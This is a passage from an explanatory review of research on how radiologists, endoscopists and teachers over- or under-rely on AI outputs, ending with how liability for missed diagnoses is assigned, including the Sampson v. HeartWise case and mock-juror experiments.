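Other evidence also points to under-reliance. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after an AI recommendation, compares its results with these radiologists' data and finds automation neglect in both. Outside imaging, *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors with access would have scored much higher if they had used it well.

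The weight of 0.26 is an average over thousands of readings in which the AI was usually about right, so it is consistent with the experiments that used misleading suggestions. A doctor can ignore much correct advice and still follow occasional bad advice, especially when unsure. The form of the output may also matter. CheXpert gave a probability for each finding, and it's easier to discount a number than to choose a different category from the one on the screen.

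### Differences between readers

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) examined 140 of the same radiologists more closely. Because they used the same data, their results do not independently confirm the earlier findings. When the radiologists estimated whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the AI made one radiologist's estimates worse by 8.9 points on a 100-point scale and improved another's by 5.6.

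Years of experience did not reliably predict which radiologists would benefit from AI, and neither did specialising in chest imaging or having used AI before. Weaker radiologists did not consistently gain more than stronger ones. Yu and colleagues measured each radiologist's skill on one group of patients and the effect of the AI on another, because someone who happens to do badly on a set of X-rays will probably do better on the same set next time, with or without AI. Using the same patients for both measurements would have made weaker radiologists appear to benefit more.

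This may still be consistent with the mammogram results, where experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions better, because the studies measured different things. Dratsch and colleagues looked at cases in which the AI's suggestion was wrong, while Yu and colleagues looked at the AI's overall effect. An experienced radiologist who trusts the AI less will reject more of its mistakes but also more of its good advice, and the two effects may roughly cancel out. The pathology experiment fits this explanation, since experts with more experience relied less on the AI whether it was right or wrong. A hospital therefore can't assume that senior doctors will benefit more from AI, even if they are harder to mislead.

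The AI's accuracy was a better predictor of how it affected radiologists' estimates. When its prediction was within 20 points of the reference answer, their estimates improved by an average of 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points out, they got worse by 16.8 points. Errors that large were rare, with 371 observations compared with 176,130 in the most accurate band. An AI can therefore help slightly on most readings and make a few much worse, while the average shows little of either effect.

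Predictions that were too high did more harm than predictions that were too low by the same amount. Some moderate underestimates were even followed by better readings. These results offer limited reassurance about missed disease, because the most extreme underestimates are the closest match to a cancer that the software fails to mark, and their effect was too uncertain to interpret. The estimated effect was 3.6 points worse, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.5 worse to 2.4 better.

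### Detection after the AI is switched off

All these experiments measured what doctors did while AI was helping them. Regular use might also weaken their ability to work without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can highlight suspected growths on the live video.

The software helps doctors find more adenomas while it is on. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a trial of 685 patients in which the software raised the share with at least one detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%, and another of 1,058 patients in which the share rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. Most of the extra adenomas in the first trial were small, and neither trial measured whether fewer people later developed cancer.

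In 2025, researchers in Poland reported on colonoscopies performed without AI, before and after doctors started using it routinely. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. They had no AI output to accept in these examinations, so this was not deference in the usual sense. They may have had less practice at searching for adenomas themselves, or may have got used to waiting for a prompt.

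The before-and-after comparison had no control group, so the result could also reflect changes in the patients, the doctors' workload or the choice of which patients were examined without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the result as a signal that needs testing, because it rests on one such study. Another study would also have to test whether detection recovers after doctors have worked without AI for a while. If the loss is real, the patients most at risk are those whose doctors normally use AI but have to examine them without it.

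### Do the laboratory results conflict with the screening trial?

In the MASAI trial, AI-supported reading found more cancers without more false positives. In the eye-tracking experiment, readers missed far more of the cancers that the software left unmarked. Both results can be true if the software helps readers find more additional cancers than it causes them to miss.

The net effect of deferring to software depends on how many cancers the software misses. If it misses 10 cancers in 100 women with cancer, and readers' sensitivity on those 10 drops by 32 percentage points, as it did for Taib and colleagues' readers, they miss about three more cancers. If the software's marks also help them find four percentage points more of the other 90, they gain between three and four, a slight net gain. If the software instead misses 35 cancers in 100, as it did in the eye-tracking case set, the same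 drop in sensitivity means 11 more missed cancers, and readers would have to find 17 percentage points more of the other 65 to break even.

The harm therefore depends heavily on how often the software is wrong, and researchers often decide that themselves.

| Experiment | Source of the output | Share wrong | Did readers also work without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Chosen by the researchers | 12 of the last 40 | No |
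| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Written for the experiment | Half | No |
| Taib and colleagues | Commercial program, selected cases | 28 of 60 | Yes, always first |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Working model | Large errors on about half | Yes, always first |
| Cîrlig and colleagues | Commercial program | Not set by the researchers | Yes, always first |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Working model | Not set by the researchers | Yes, mostly in random order |

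A high error rate in an experiment exaggerates the total harm, but it may understate how readily doctors would accept any one error, because people who catch a program making mistakes become warier of it, as the senior residents apparently did. Dratsch and colleagues partly allowed for this by starting with ten correct suggestions, though ten cases are far fewer than a doctor would read in a year of screening.

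Two-thirds of the women in the eye-tracking experiment had cancer, compared with fewer than 1 in 100 in ordinary screening. Readers search harder when they expect to find cancer, so the temptation to move on quickly is probably stronger in a real session, where nearly every unmarked mammogram is normal. The 14 healthy women with false marks must also have had unusually confusing mammograms, because unaided readers would have recalled about four in five of these women.

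Invented outputs raise a different problem. A researcher can attach a wrong category to a mammogram that real software would hardly ever get wrong, so doctors may face mistakes they would rarely meet at work. The eye-tracking experiment is more convincing in this respect because its errors were real. Readers working alone found 71% of the cancers the software missed, so some of them were evidently not too hard for people.

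Doctors in an experiment may not try as hard as they would with real patients, because nobody gets hurt if they give a wrong answer. Agarwal and colleagues offered some of their radiologists a chance to earn a $120 bonus for accuracy, and it made no significant difference to the effect of the AI. The participants were also about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays for real patients. Lack of effort is therefore an unlikely explanation for the results, although the risk of missing a patient's cancer is a stronger motive than $120.

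In the MASAI trial, radiologists were supposed to switch on the software's marks only at the end of their reading, and two of them read each of the highest-scoring mammograms. In most of the experiments, the doctor saw the output while forming a judgement and had no colleague to catch a mistake. These differences may explain some of the gap between the trial's results and those of the experiments.

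The experiments give good reason to think that doctors in the trial sometimes deferred to the software, but they can't show how much. The trial makes it unlikely that deference cancelled the benefit of using that software at that centre. A programme with weaker software, or one that shows marks from the start, might not get the same result.

Most of the experiments lasted only a session or two, and deference may grow over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. Some still overruled about half of its flags, while others accepted nearly all. Patient mortality did not change.

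The falling rejection rate suggests that the underreliance in the chest X-ray experiment might fade with use. The rate could have fallen because the radiologists learned how good the AI was, or because they checked it less. Each radiologist's monthly workload nearly doubled over the same period, which would make them less inclined to check. To tell learning from overreliance, the researchers would need to know how many of the accepted flags were wrong.

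## Experiments on teachers reviewing AI marks

The largest test of whether teachers correct wrong AI marks took place in Greece. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 teachers a student's exercise in their own subject that had been wrongly marked 5 out of 10. About half the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and the rest read that an AI grading system had. The researchers had chosen the mark in both cases, so the groups differed only in the label they saw.

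The researchers also varied whether the AI's mark was too low (the harsh version) or too high (the lenient version). Each teacher had a checklist showing which of the student's five answers were correct. In the harsh version four were correct, so the work deserved an 8. In the lenient version only one was, so it deserved a 2. The researchers measured the gap between each teacher's mark and the fair one. A teacher who kept the AI's 5 had a gap of 3, and a teacher who followed the checklist had a gap of 0.

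| Version | Fair mark | Average gap, colleague label | Average gap, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

The last column allows for differences in the teachers' subjects, counties and backgrounds.

### What the 22% measures

Goulas and colleagues report that the gap after a harsh mark was 22% larger with the AI label, with a confidence interval from about 8% to 36%. The 22% is the adjusted difference of 0.30 marks divided by 1.38, the average gap with the colleague label. It does not mean that 22% of teachers deferred to the AI, or that students lost 22% of their marks. The unadjusted difference between the two averages is 0.20 marks, or about 14%. The AI label probably made teachers correct harsh marks less, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

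The label made no significant difference to lenient marks. Under both labels, teachers corrected these less well than harsh marks, leaving a larger average gap, perhaps because they don't like giving marks as low as 2 out of 10.

The researchers registered the experiment in advance as *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024). They planned for 600 participants in two groups, one for each label, but the registration does not mention comparing harsh and lenient marks. Averaged over both versions, the AI label widened the gap by only about 0.1 marks. An effect found in only one half of the results is more likely to be a fluke if nobody planned to look at the halves separately, but here the difference between the halves was itself statistically significant.

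### The pull of any visible mark

Teachers who were told a colleague had given the harsh mark still ended up 1.38 marks away from the fair one, even with a checklist. If the suggested 5 caused all of that gap, just under half of the three-mark error remained after their review. The AI label added another 7 to 10 percentage points to that share. On this reading, most of the harm came from anchoring on a wrong mark, whatever its source, and a smaller part came from extra deference to AI.

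The experiment cannot confirm that split, because no group marked the work without a suggestion. Some teachers might have given part credit for a wrong answer anyway, or avoided marks near the ends of the scale. Since 5 is the midpoint, a general preference for middle marks would look the same as anchoring.

Older exam research includes the missing comparison between re-marking with and without the first examiner's marks. Ofqual's *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015) describes a 1979 study by Murphy in which senior examiners re-marked 200 scripts. Their marks differed from the first examiner's by an average of 2.74 marks when they could see the first marks and 5.51 when they could not.

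Vidal Rodeiro (2007), in *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models*, repeated the comparison with GCSE scripts. In Classical Greek, experienced examiners gave exactly the original mark to 50% of scripts when it was visible and to 17% when it was hidden. The effect was even clearer in English, where the original marks averaged 22.1 out of 40. Two experienced examiners gave an average of 25.3 when they re-marked the scripts without seeing the original marks, and 22.7 when they could see them. Seeing the marks removed about four-fifths of the difference between their average and the original examiners'.

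Those examiners could also see the first examiner's comments, so Vidal Rodeiro suggests that they may have been unable to ignore the earlier judgement, or that the comments may have shown them good reasons for it. Crisp and Johnson (2005), in *The use of annotations in examination marking*, similarly suggest that annotations may be part of how examiners reach a decision. But if the first examiner overlooked something important, the comments may make the second more likely to overlook it too.

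The influence of a first mark can also make the second one more accurate. In an Ofqual trial, 32 senior examiners re-marked scripts from three exams under several procedures. Marks from examiners who reviewed the original marking were closer to the estimated true mark than marks from a single examiner working blind. Ofqual had estimated the true mark by averaging the blind marks, which should have favoured blind marking. Of the original marks, 74% were already within two marks of the estimate. In the Greek experiment, the first mark was always three marks out, so any movement towards it made the second mark less accurate.

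### Why the AI label mattered for harsh marks

After giving their own mark, the teachers rated the person or AI that had given the first one. Goulas and colleagues used these ratings to estimate how the label had affected the teachers' marks. In the harsh version, perceived ability accounted for 73% of the label's effect. Perceived responsibility, meaning how far teachers saw the marker as accountable for its decisions, accounted for 47%. The two estimates come from separate calculations and overlap, so they can't be added. The researchers suggest that harshness made the AI look competent. In the lenient version, teachers' low opinion of the AI seems to have made them more willing to correct it.

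This explanation does not fit all of the paper's results. Teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions, though the difference was smaller in the harsh one, so they probably did not defer more to the AI because they thought it more able. The order of the questions is another problem, because a teacher who had just left a 5 unchanged had a reason to rate its source favourably. Goulas and colleagues describe this part of the evidence as suggestive.

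The teachers were reluctant to let AI do their marking, rating their willingness at an average of −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5. Megalokonomou told PsyPost that she was most surprised by the gap between what teachers said about AI and how they behaved. "Distrust didn’t make them more vigilant," she said (Dolan, 2026, *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*). Alberdi and colleagues found a similar mismatch among mammogram readers.

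The label's effect on harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. These comparisons are tentative because the estimates for some of the groups overlap, but they give schools some reason not to assume that the teachers most enthusiastic about using AI will be the best at checking its marks.

### Instructors who change many of the AI's outputs

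Studies of working tools are more encouraging. *CoGrader* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to mark project reports and explain its scores. Twelve university instructors and teaching assistants used it to grade five reports from a master's course in data visualisation. They separated the marking criteria that the AI could largely handle from those for which its output was only a reference. On the reference criteria, they changed or overrode an average of 64% of the AI's scores and comments. Their final marks correlated closely with the course's original marks (0.90).

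The 64% excludes the criteria left largely to the AI, which made up more than two-fifths of those in use. Nine of the twelve participants said they had checked most of the facts behind the AI's output on those criteria, while the other three skipped minor points such as grammar. The participants also knew they were testing a tool designed for editing AI output, and five reports in 50 minutes is a lighter load than a whole class's work.

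In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) tested a tool called FeedbackWriter with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants in an economics course at the University of Michigan. For each of about 35 points in the rubric, GPT-4o highlighted relevant sentences in the essay, judged whether the student had met the requirement, and drafted a comment. The comment boxes started empty, so students received only what a teaching assistant entered. Some teaching assistants used the AI on the first assignment and the others used it on the second.

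The assistants kept 88.7% of the AI's judgements and reversed the rest. Students who received AI-assisted feedback improved their drafts by 23 percentage points on average, compared with 17 for those who received feedback written without AI. But they did no better on a later test of the same material, and the assistants saved no time.

GPT-4o also scored the drafts, using the same method that had produced the suggestions. If it wrongly marked an essay as lacking a required point and the assistant passed this on, a student who then spelled the point out would get a higher score for fixing a problem that had never existed. The later test is a more independent measure of the benefit because people graded it without knowing which feedback the students had received.

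### Why a high rate of changes proves little

Suppose an AI gives 100 scores and 20 are wrong. One teacher changes 64 scores but none of the 20 wrong ones. Another changes only 15, all of which were wrong. The second teacher is the better reviewer despite making fewer changes, so a researcher needs to know which scores were wrong and what the teacher did with each.

Chen and colleagues planted no errors and did not test whether each change made a score more accurate. Some changes may have corrected mistakes, while others may have reworded a comment or replaced one reasonable score with another.

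In FeedbackWriter, an expert checked 2,100 of GPT-4o's judgements on 60 essays and agreed with 84.6% of them. At that rate, about 154 in every 1,000 judgements would be wrong, but the assistants reversed only about 113. Even if every reversal was right, they would have missed about 41 of the 154 errors, or more than a quarter. This estimate is only illustrative, because it relies on one expert, who may have read the rubric more strictly than the assistants did.

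On first drafts, assistants reversed 4.74 of the AI's judgements per essay in the first assignment but only 0.67 in the second. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to clearer rubrics that made the AI more accurate. The second group of assistants could also have checked less carefully, and the number of reversals alone cannot rule this out.

All the assistants interviewed said they had made their own judgement before checking the AI's. They also said the AI tended to be stricter than they were, which they liked because a false alarm is easier to check than a missed mistake. Strictness makes sense for comments on a draft, but it is less reassuring for marks, because harsh errors were the ones Greek teachers corrected less when they thought an AI had made them.

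The assistants' scores were more consistent with one another when they used the AI. They may have applied the rubric more carefully, or they may all have moved their scores towards the AI's suggestions, whether or not those were right.

Teachers notice some errors in AI marks. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work*, ran a pilot with 19 teachers in Washington state, where the AI scored about 92% of submitted work in a typical class. One teacher found that it had marked some students out of 20 on an assessment worth 10. A wrong but plausible mark, such as 12 for an essay worth 16, is harder to spot, and the pilot did not measure how many such errors teachers missed.

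### Gaps in the evidence

This evidence is thin compared with radiology's, which includes experiments on commercial software's real mistakes and the MASAI trial. The Greek experiment tested each teacher on a single exercise, in a survey that typically took seven minutes, and provided a checklist that teachers wouldn't have when marking real essays. Goulas and colleagues note that ambiguity, time pressure and tiredness could make teachers defer more or rely on their own judgement. None of the studies of teachers lasted long enough to show whether they check AI marks less after months of mostly correct ones.

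Education research has compared how people respond to the same wrong output when it is labelled as human and when it is labelled as AI. The main imaging experiments lacked this comparison, and without it researchers can easily mistake the ordinary influence of a colleague's opinion for a special tendency to defer to software.

Two registered trials could fill some of the gaps. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), in *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, planned to recruit about 1,500 teachers. Some would see no AI mark, some a mark alone, and some a mark with background on the task and a one-sentence reason. The AI's accuracy would also vary, so the trial could measure both how much an AI mark influences teachers and whether explanations help them reject wrong marks. Data collection was due to finish by the end of January 2026, but the registry listed no results in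 March.

The other trial, *Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026), planned for 3,000 teachers to mark real student work under randomly assigned student names. A third would work without AI, a third with an ordinary chatbot, and a third with an assistant designed to give either fair or harsh guidance. The trial would test whether AI advice reduces or increases any bias linked to a student's name. It was due to end in July 2026, and no results have appeared so far. EducationHQ's article on the Greek experiment, *Teachers more likely to trust AI than humans even when it's wrong*, still described the team's work on grading bias as a future project.

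## Who is held responsible for a missed diagnosis

A patient harmed by a missed diagnosis can sue the doctor who read the scan, the hospital that chose the software or the company that developed it. Courts have long experience of deciding whether a doctor was careless, but much less of deciding claims against hospitals or developers over AI. No court appears to have decided a case about a diagnosis that a radiologist missed while using modern AI. The nearest evidence comes from an Alabama case about heart-screening software and from experiments in which members of the public acted as jurors.

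### How a claim would run

In the United States and England, a patient who sues a doctor for negligence has to prove that the doctor's work fell below the standard of care and that this caused the harm. If the doctor missed a tumour, for example, expert witnesses look at the old scan and tell the court whether a reasonably competent radiologist would have seen it. To prove causation, the patient has to show that an earlier diagnosis would probably have led to a better outcome.

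Software complicates the comparison with a competent radiologist, who could be assumed to work with or without it. In the eye-tracking experiment by Taib and colleagues, a typical reader working alone found 71% of the cancers that the software had missed, but only 39% when using the software. A defendant who missed one of these cancers therefore made a fairly unusual mistake for a competent radiologist working alone, but did what most would have done with the same program. However, Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) suggests that the standard of care could come to include AI, in which case a radiologist who refused to use a good program might have to explain why.

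A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence, but many American radiologists work for separate practices, and the hospital may argue that it is not responsible for them. A patient can also accuse the hospital itself of negligence, for example for buying a program without testing it on local patients, setting the operating threshold badly or ignoring signs that the software had stopped working well. These accusations matter most when software clears scans without a radiologist, because there is no radiologist's reading to criticise.

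A claim against the developer would usually rely on product liability, which makes a company pay for harm caused by a defective product. The patient has to prove that the product was defective, but in many cases not that the company was careless. One missed tumour does not prove a defect, since every program misses some. The patient might argue that the developer should have set a lower threshold. The developer could reply that this would have given doctors too many false alarms, as the MASAI figures suggest.

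American developers have other defences too. Courts have often been reluctant to treat software as a product. A medical device maker can generally meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor rather than the patient. Federal law also blocks many claims about devices that passed the FDA's most demanding review, but most image-reading AI has come through an easier route that gives its makers less protection.

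| Defendant | What the patient has to show | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | A competent doctor would have made the diagnosis | The finding was easy to miss |
| Hospital | It answers for the doctor, or was careless in choosing, setting up or monitoring the software | The doctor was not an employee, or the hospital reasonably relied on the developer's figures |
| Developer | The product was defective, or its warnings were inadequate | All such programs miss some disease, and the doctor was supposed to check |

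The patient must also prove cause in each claim. To blame the developer for an omission error, the patient has to show that the doctor would have found the tumour without the software, which is rarely possible from a single case file. Blaming the doctor is simpler, because the tumour was on the screen and the doctor signed the report.

### "The doctor makes the final decision"

Developers often state in a licence or label that their software only assists the doctor, who makes the final decision. This statement is partly a safety instruction. The World Health Organization holds that final decisions should remain with humans (Gitau, 2026, *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*), and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

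Negligence depends on who had a duty to do what, so a contract that gives every medical judgement to the doctor helps the developer argue that diagnosis was never its job. The contract also helps the developer dispute causation by arguing that the doctor's decision, not the software's output, harmed the patient. If the instructions tell radiologists to read the whole image themselves, a radiologist who relied on the software's marks has not followed them, and the patient's lawyer can present this as evidence of carelessness.

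A contract between a developer and a hospital can't normally take away the rights of a patient who never signed it, but it can determine whether the developer or the hospital ends up paying. For instance, an indemnification clause may require the hospital to cover the developer's losses if a patient sues, so the hospital could have to pay a judgment against the developer.

### The Alabama heart-screening case

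The Alabama Supreme Court issued its opinion in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (SC-2022-0847, text on Justia) in May 2023. Joshua Sampson was 29 when he went to a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, in August 2015. His father had recently died of a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to know whether anyone had inherited it. The clinic belonged to two family doctors, who licensed a screening program from a Texas company, HeartWise.

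The program consisted of up to 31 tests. Clinic staff carried them out and sent the measurements to Texas, where HeartWise staff entered them into its software. The software compared each result with set protocols and labelled it "normal" or "abnormal". No doctor at HeartWise reviewed the report before it went back to the clinic. The software was much simpler than a modern image reader, but it had a similar role. It produced a finding, and a doctor was supposed to decide what it meant.

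Sampson's report listed the measurements from his heart ultrasound as normal. One of the clinic's doctors later testified that nobody had interpreted the images before Sampson died, and that he believed HeartWise had not received them. At a follow-up visit, a nurse practitioner advised Sampson to lose weight, exercise and stop using tobacco. According to his mother, the nurse also told him he was healthy. He collapsed and died 17 days later, and an autopsy found hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital heart condition.

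His widow, Alicia Sampson, sued the doctors for negligence, and the clinic and HeartWise for negligence and fraud. A lower court ruled for all the defendants without a trial. The state supreme court reached different results on different parts of the claim.

| Allegation | Supreme court's decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence by HeartWise | Ended | No claim or evidence that HeartWise did its own tasks badly |
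| Fraud by HeartWise | Revived | Evidence that its website helped persuade Sampson to go |
| Negligence by the clinic and doctors | Revived | They had never asked the lower court to rule on it |
| Fraud by the clinic | Ended | No evidence that its sign and brochures changed what he did |

The court revived the negligence claim against the doctors on procedural grounds alone and sent the case back for further proceedings. It did not find anyone liable or decide whether the doctors had been careless.

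HeartWise's licence said that the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care." Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, says the developer escaped liability because of this agreement, but the court had several reasons. The court used the licence to work out which tasks belonged to HeartWise, and concluded that the company could have failed at them in two ways, by entering measurements wrongly or by using inaccurate protocols. Alicia Sampson instead accused HeartWise of misreading the tests and failing to diagnose the disease. Reading the tests and making the diagnosis were the doctors' work.

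Her own experts also did little to help her claim against the company. A cardiologist testified that the program suited people in their 50s and that the clinic should never have used it for a 29-year-old. "I'm not criticizing HeartWise," he said. She argued on appeal that HeartWise had designed the program negligently, but she had not alleged this in her complaint and no expert had said so. Finally, the court held that the errors she described concerned medical care. Such errors fall under a state malpractice law, which both sides agreed did not apply to HeartWise.

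The ruling therefore gives developers of image-reading AI less protection than a summary of it might suggest. HeartWise compared its software to an X-ray, which a doctor interprets, but an AI that reads X-rays does some of the interpreting. If it fails to mark a visible tumour, the patient can argue that the software itself failed. This resembles an allegation of inaccurate protocols, which the court treated as HeartWise's responsibility. The patient would still need to make that allegation from the start and find an expert to support it.

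The fraud ruling suggests that a developer that tells patients its software finds disease may have to answer for that statement, even if arguing in court that only doctors do so protects it from a negligence claim. A HeartWise brochure said that its assessment "[e]liminates months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis" for several heart conditions, while its lawyers described the program as screening, not diagnosis. The fraud claim against the company rested on similar material on its website. The court did not decide whether the advertising was false, because HeartWise had not raised that point in time.

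### What mock jurors decide

In a 2025 experiment published in the journal NEJM AI, Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how AI affects the blame a radiologist receives for a missed diagnosis. They asked 1,334 adults to read an invented case in which a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer, and to decide whether the radiologist was liable. Each participant read one of five versions. The first did not mention AI, in the second the AI had also missed the problem, and in the third the AI had found it. The other two added information about the AI's error rates. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes the results for the brain bleed.

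The team reused the brain-bleed case in a second experiment, published in Nature Health in March 2026 and summarised in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. This time the AI always flagged the bleed, and all 282 participants were told that the radiologist had missed it. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards.

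| What mock jurors read about the missed brain bleed | Share who found against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| *2025 experiment* | |
| No AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% |
| The AI missed it too, with its error rate disclosed | About a third |
| The AI flagged it | 72.9% |
| *2026 experiment* | |
| The AI flagged it, and the radiologist read the scan once | 74.7% |
| The AI flagged it, and the radiologist read the scan before and after | 52.9% |

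In the cancer case, 78.7% of participants found against the radiologist when the AI had flagged the cancer, and 63.5% did when the AI had missed it too. Overruling a correct flag therefore raised the share who found against the radiologist by about 15 percentage points for the cancer and 23 for the bleed. Compared with using no AI, having an AI that also missed the abnormality lowered that share by much less, if at all. The difference was about six points for the bleed, which is small enough to be chance.

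With a second reading, the share of jurors who sided against the radiologist fell close to the 56% from the earlier version without AI. Penn State reports that jurors were almost 50% more likely to side against the radiologist after a single reading than after two, but the relative increase calculated from the percentages is 41%, or about 22 percentage points. If the two groups were the same size, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference is 11 to 33 points.

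The experiment can't show why the second reading helped. Jurors may have given the radiologist credit for forming an independent opinion, or just for looking twice. A third version, in which the radiologist read the scan twice after seeing the flag, would have separated these explanations. Jurors' approval of reading the scan before seeing the flag also doesn't establish that this makes radiologists more accurate.

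### The effect of disclosing error rates

When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling jurors its false omission rate (the share of scans the software clears that do contain the disease) reduced the share who found against the radiologist from half to a third. According to Brown University, Bernstein explains the results by saying that people tend to think AI gets everything right, and become more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it once they know that it makes mistakes. This explanation fits cases where the radiologist overruled a flag from the AI better than cases where both missed the bleed. When both missed it, a low error rate may instead suggest that the bleed was unusually hard to see, because software that is rarely wrong about the scans it clears had missed it too.

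A low false omission rate can be misleading because it depends heavily on how rare the disease is. If 0.6% of women being screened have cancer, software that clears everyone has a false omission rate of just 0.6%. A patient's lawyer would do better to ask for the software's sensitivity, which in this example is zero.

The most helpful figure for a radiologist who overruled a flag is the share of flags that are wrong. One wrong dismissal is easier to understand if the radiologist has to dismiss dozens of false alarms for each real cancer, as at the lowest MASAI threshold. A judge would have to decide which of these figures jurors may hear, and whether they describe the hospital's own patients.

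### What written cases can predict about courts

The researchers assigned the versions at random, so they can be fairly confident that the differences in verdicts came from what jurors read about the AI. The participants were members of the public, as real jurors are. Penn State points out that most malpractice cases settle privately or take years to reach a verdict, so invented cases give researchers information they couldn't otherwise get.

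The percentages are a poor forecast of how often radiologists would lose in court. The participants read a short account, without competing experts or a judge's instructions. They knew there had been a bleed, which can make a missed one look more obvious than it was. They also answered individually, while a real jury has to discuss the case.

Jury discussion could make the effect of AI larger or smaller. Before any discussion, a majority of twelve jurors like the people in the 2025 experiment would side against the radiologist about 92% of the time if the AI had flagged the bleed, and about 39% of the time if the AI had also missed it. The 23-point gap between individuals would become a 53-point gap between jury majorities. But a good expert witness could persuade the whole jury that the flag was easy to dismiss, and the gap might disappear.

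The experiments are most useful for predicting the direction of the effect in American cases. They are less useful for places such as England, where a judge normally decides medical negligence cases without a jury. Even in the United States, the effect may appear mainly in settlements, because lawyers who expect a flag to influence a jury will demand or offer more money before trial.

### Why agreement can be the safer course

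A radiologist reading a flagged scan doesn't yet know whether the flag is right. If 1,000 flagged scans each had a 2% chance of showing disease, and the radiologist dismissed them all as they normally would, they would miss about 20 diagnoses. If all 20 patients sued, and won as often as the brain-bleed patient did with the mock jurors, the radiologist would lose about 15 cases, compared with about 11 without AI. Real patients sue far less often, but the flag still raises the legal risk of each miss.

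Ordering another test for all 1,000 patients would remove this risk, but 980 people without the disease would have tests they did not need. Most of that burden falls on them or whoever pays for their care, so a radiologist who thinks mainly about lawsuits has little reason not to order the tests. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that biases in how people judge these cases encourage radiologists not to disagree with AI, and that patients face anxiety, discomfort and follow-up tests as a result.

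The incentive to defer to the software is weaker when it clears a scan. A radiologist who ignores a faint shadow is somewhat better protected legally than if the software had marked it, but half of the mock jurors still found against a radiologist who missed the same abnormality as the AI. Ordering another test remains the safest legal choice. The most likely effect is therefore that radiologists order more tests when the software flags something. They may also search less when it flags nothing, but this is less certain.

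Some of the extra testing could help patients, since doctors also dismiss correct flags. But it would do so by giving less weight to the doctor's judgement, which is the reason for having a reviewer. Fear of being sued could have contributed to the falling rejection rate in the pulmonary embolism study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, but so could growing trust or a heavier workload. None of these experiments measured whether liability changes what doctors do.

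Hospitals can reduce the incentive to defer to the software by recording why a radiologist dismissed a flag. If the dismissal proves wrong, a jury could then see the reason for it, such as that the marked spot had not changed since a scan three years earlier. Without a recorded reason, the jury would know only that the software was right and the doctor disagreed with it. But writing a note for every false alarm would take time, especially at a hospital that set a low threshold for flags and so had many false alarms.

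### The moral crumple zone and the responsibility gap

A court can hold a doctor liable without settling whether the doctor deserves the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame a human who had only limited control over an automated system. The front of a car crumples to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the nearest human operator can likewise absorb the blame and protect the reputation of the technology and the organisations behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators received much of the early blame, although a control room light had misled them about whether a valve was closed.

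A radiologist can be in a similar position, because the developer chose the training data and the hospital chose the program and the workload, but the radiologist's name is on the report. The argument is strongest when the doctor could not have checked the software's work. Bettelheim reports two examples. Legal and medical experts say that triage software might misjudge how urgent a case is without the doctor knowing. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of American doctors, says that software might recommend a plausible treatment based on incomplete test results that the doctor can't verify.

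The argument is weaker for a tumour on a mammogram that the radiologist had open on the screen. The readers in the eye-tracking experiment could find most of the unmarked cancers when they worked without the software, so it had not removed their ability to see them. But the software probably made them less likely to use that ability, and a hospital that buys it can foresee this. Warning radiologists to stay alert is a weak precaution if they have no time to follow the warning during the working day.

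The philosopher Andreas Matthias describes a different problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the principle that people can fairly be held responsible only for things they could foresee and control to some extent. A learning machine's behaviour comes partly from its experience, not only from rules its makers wrote. If neither its makers nor its operators can predict what it will do, Matthias concludes, nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of the harms that result. Society then has to choose between giving up such machines and accepting the gap.

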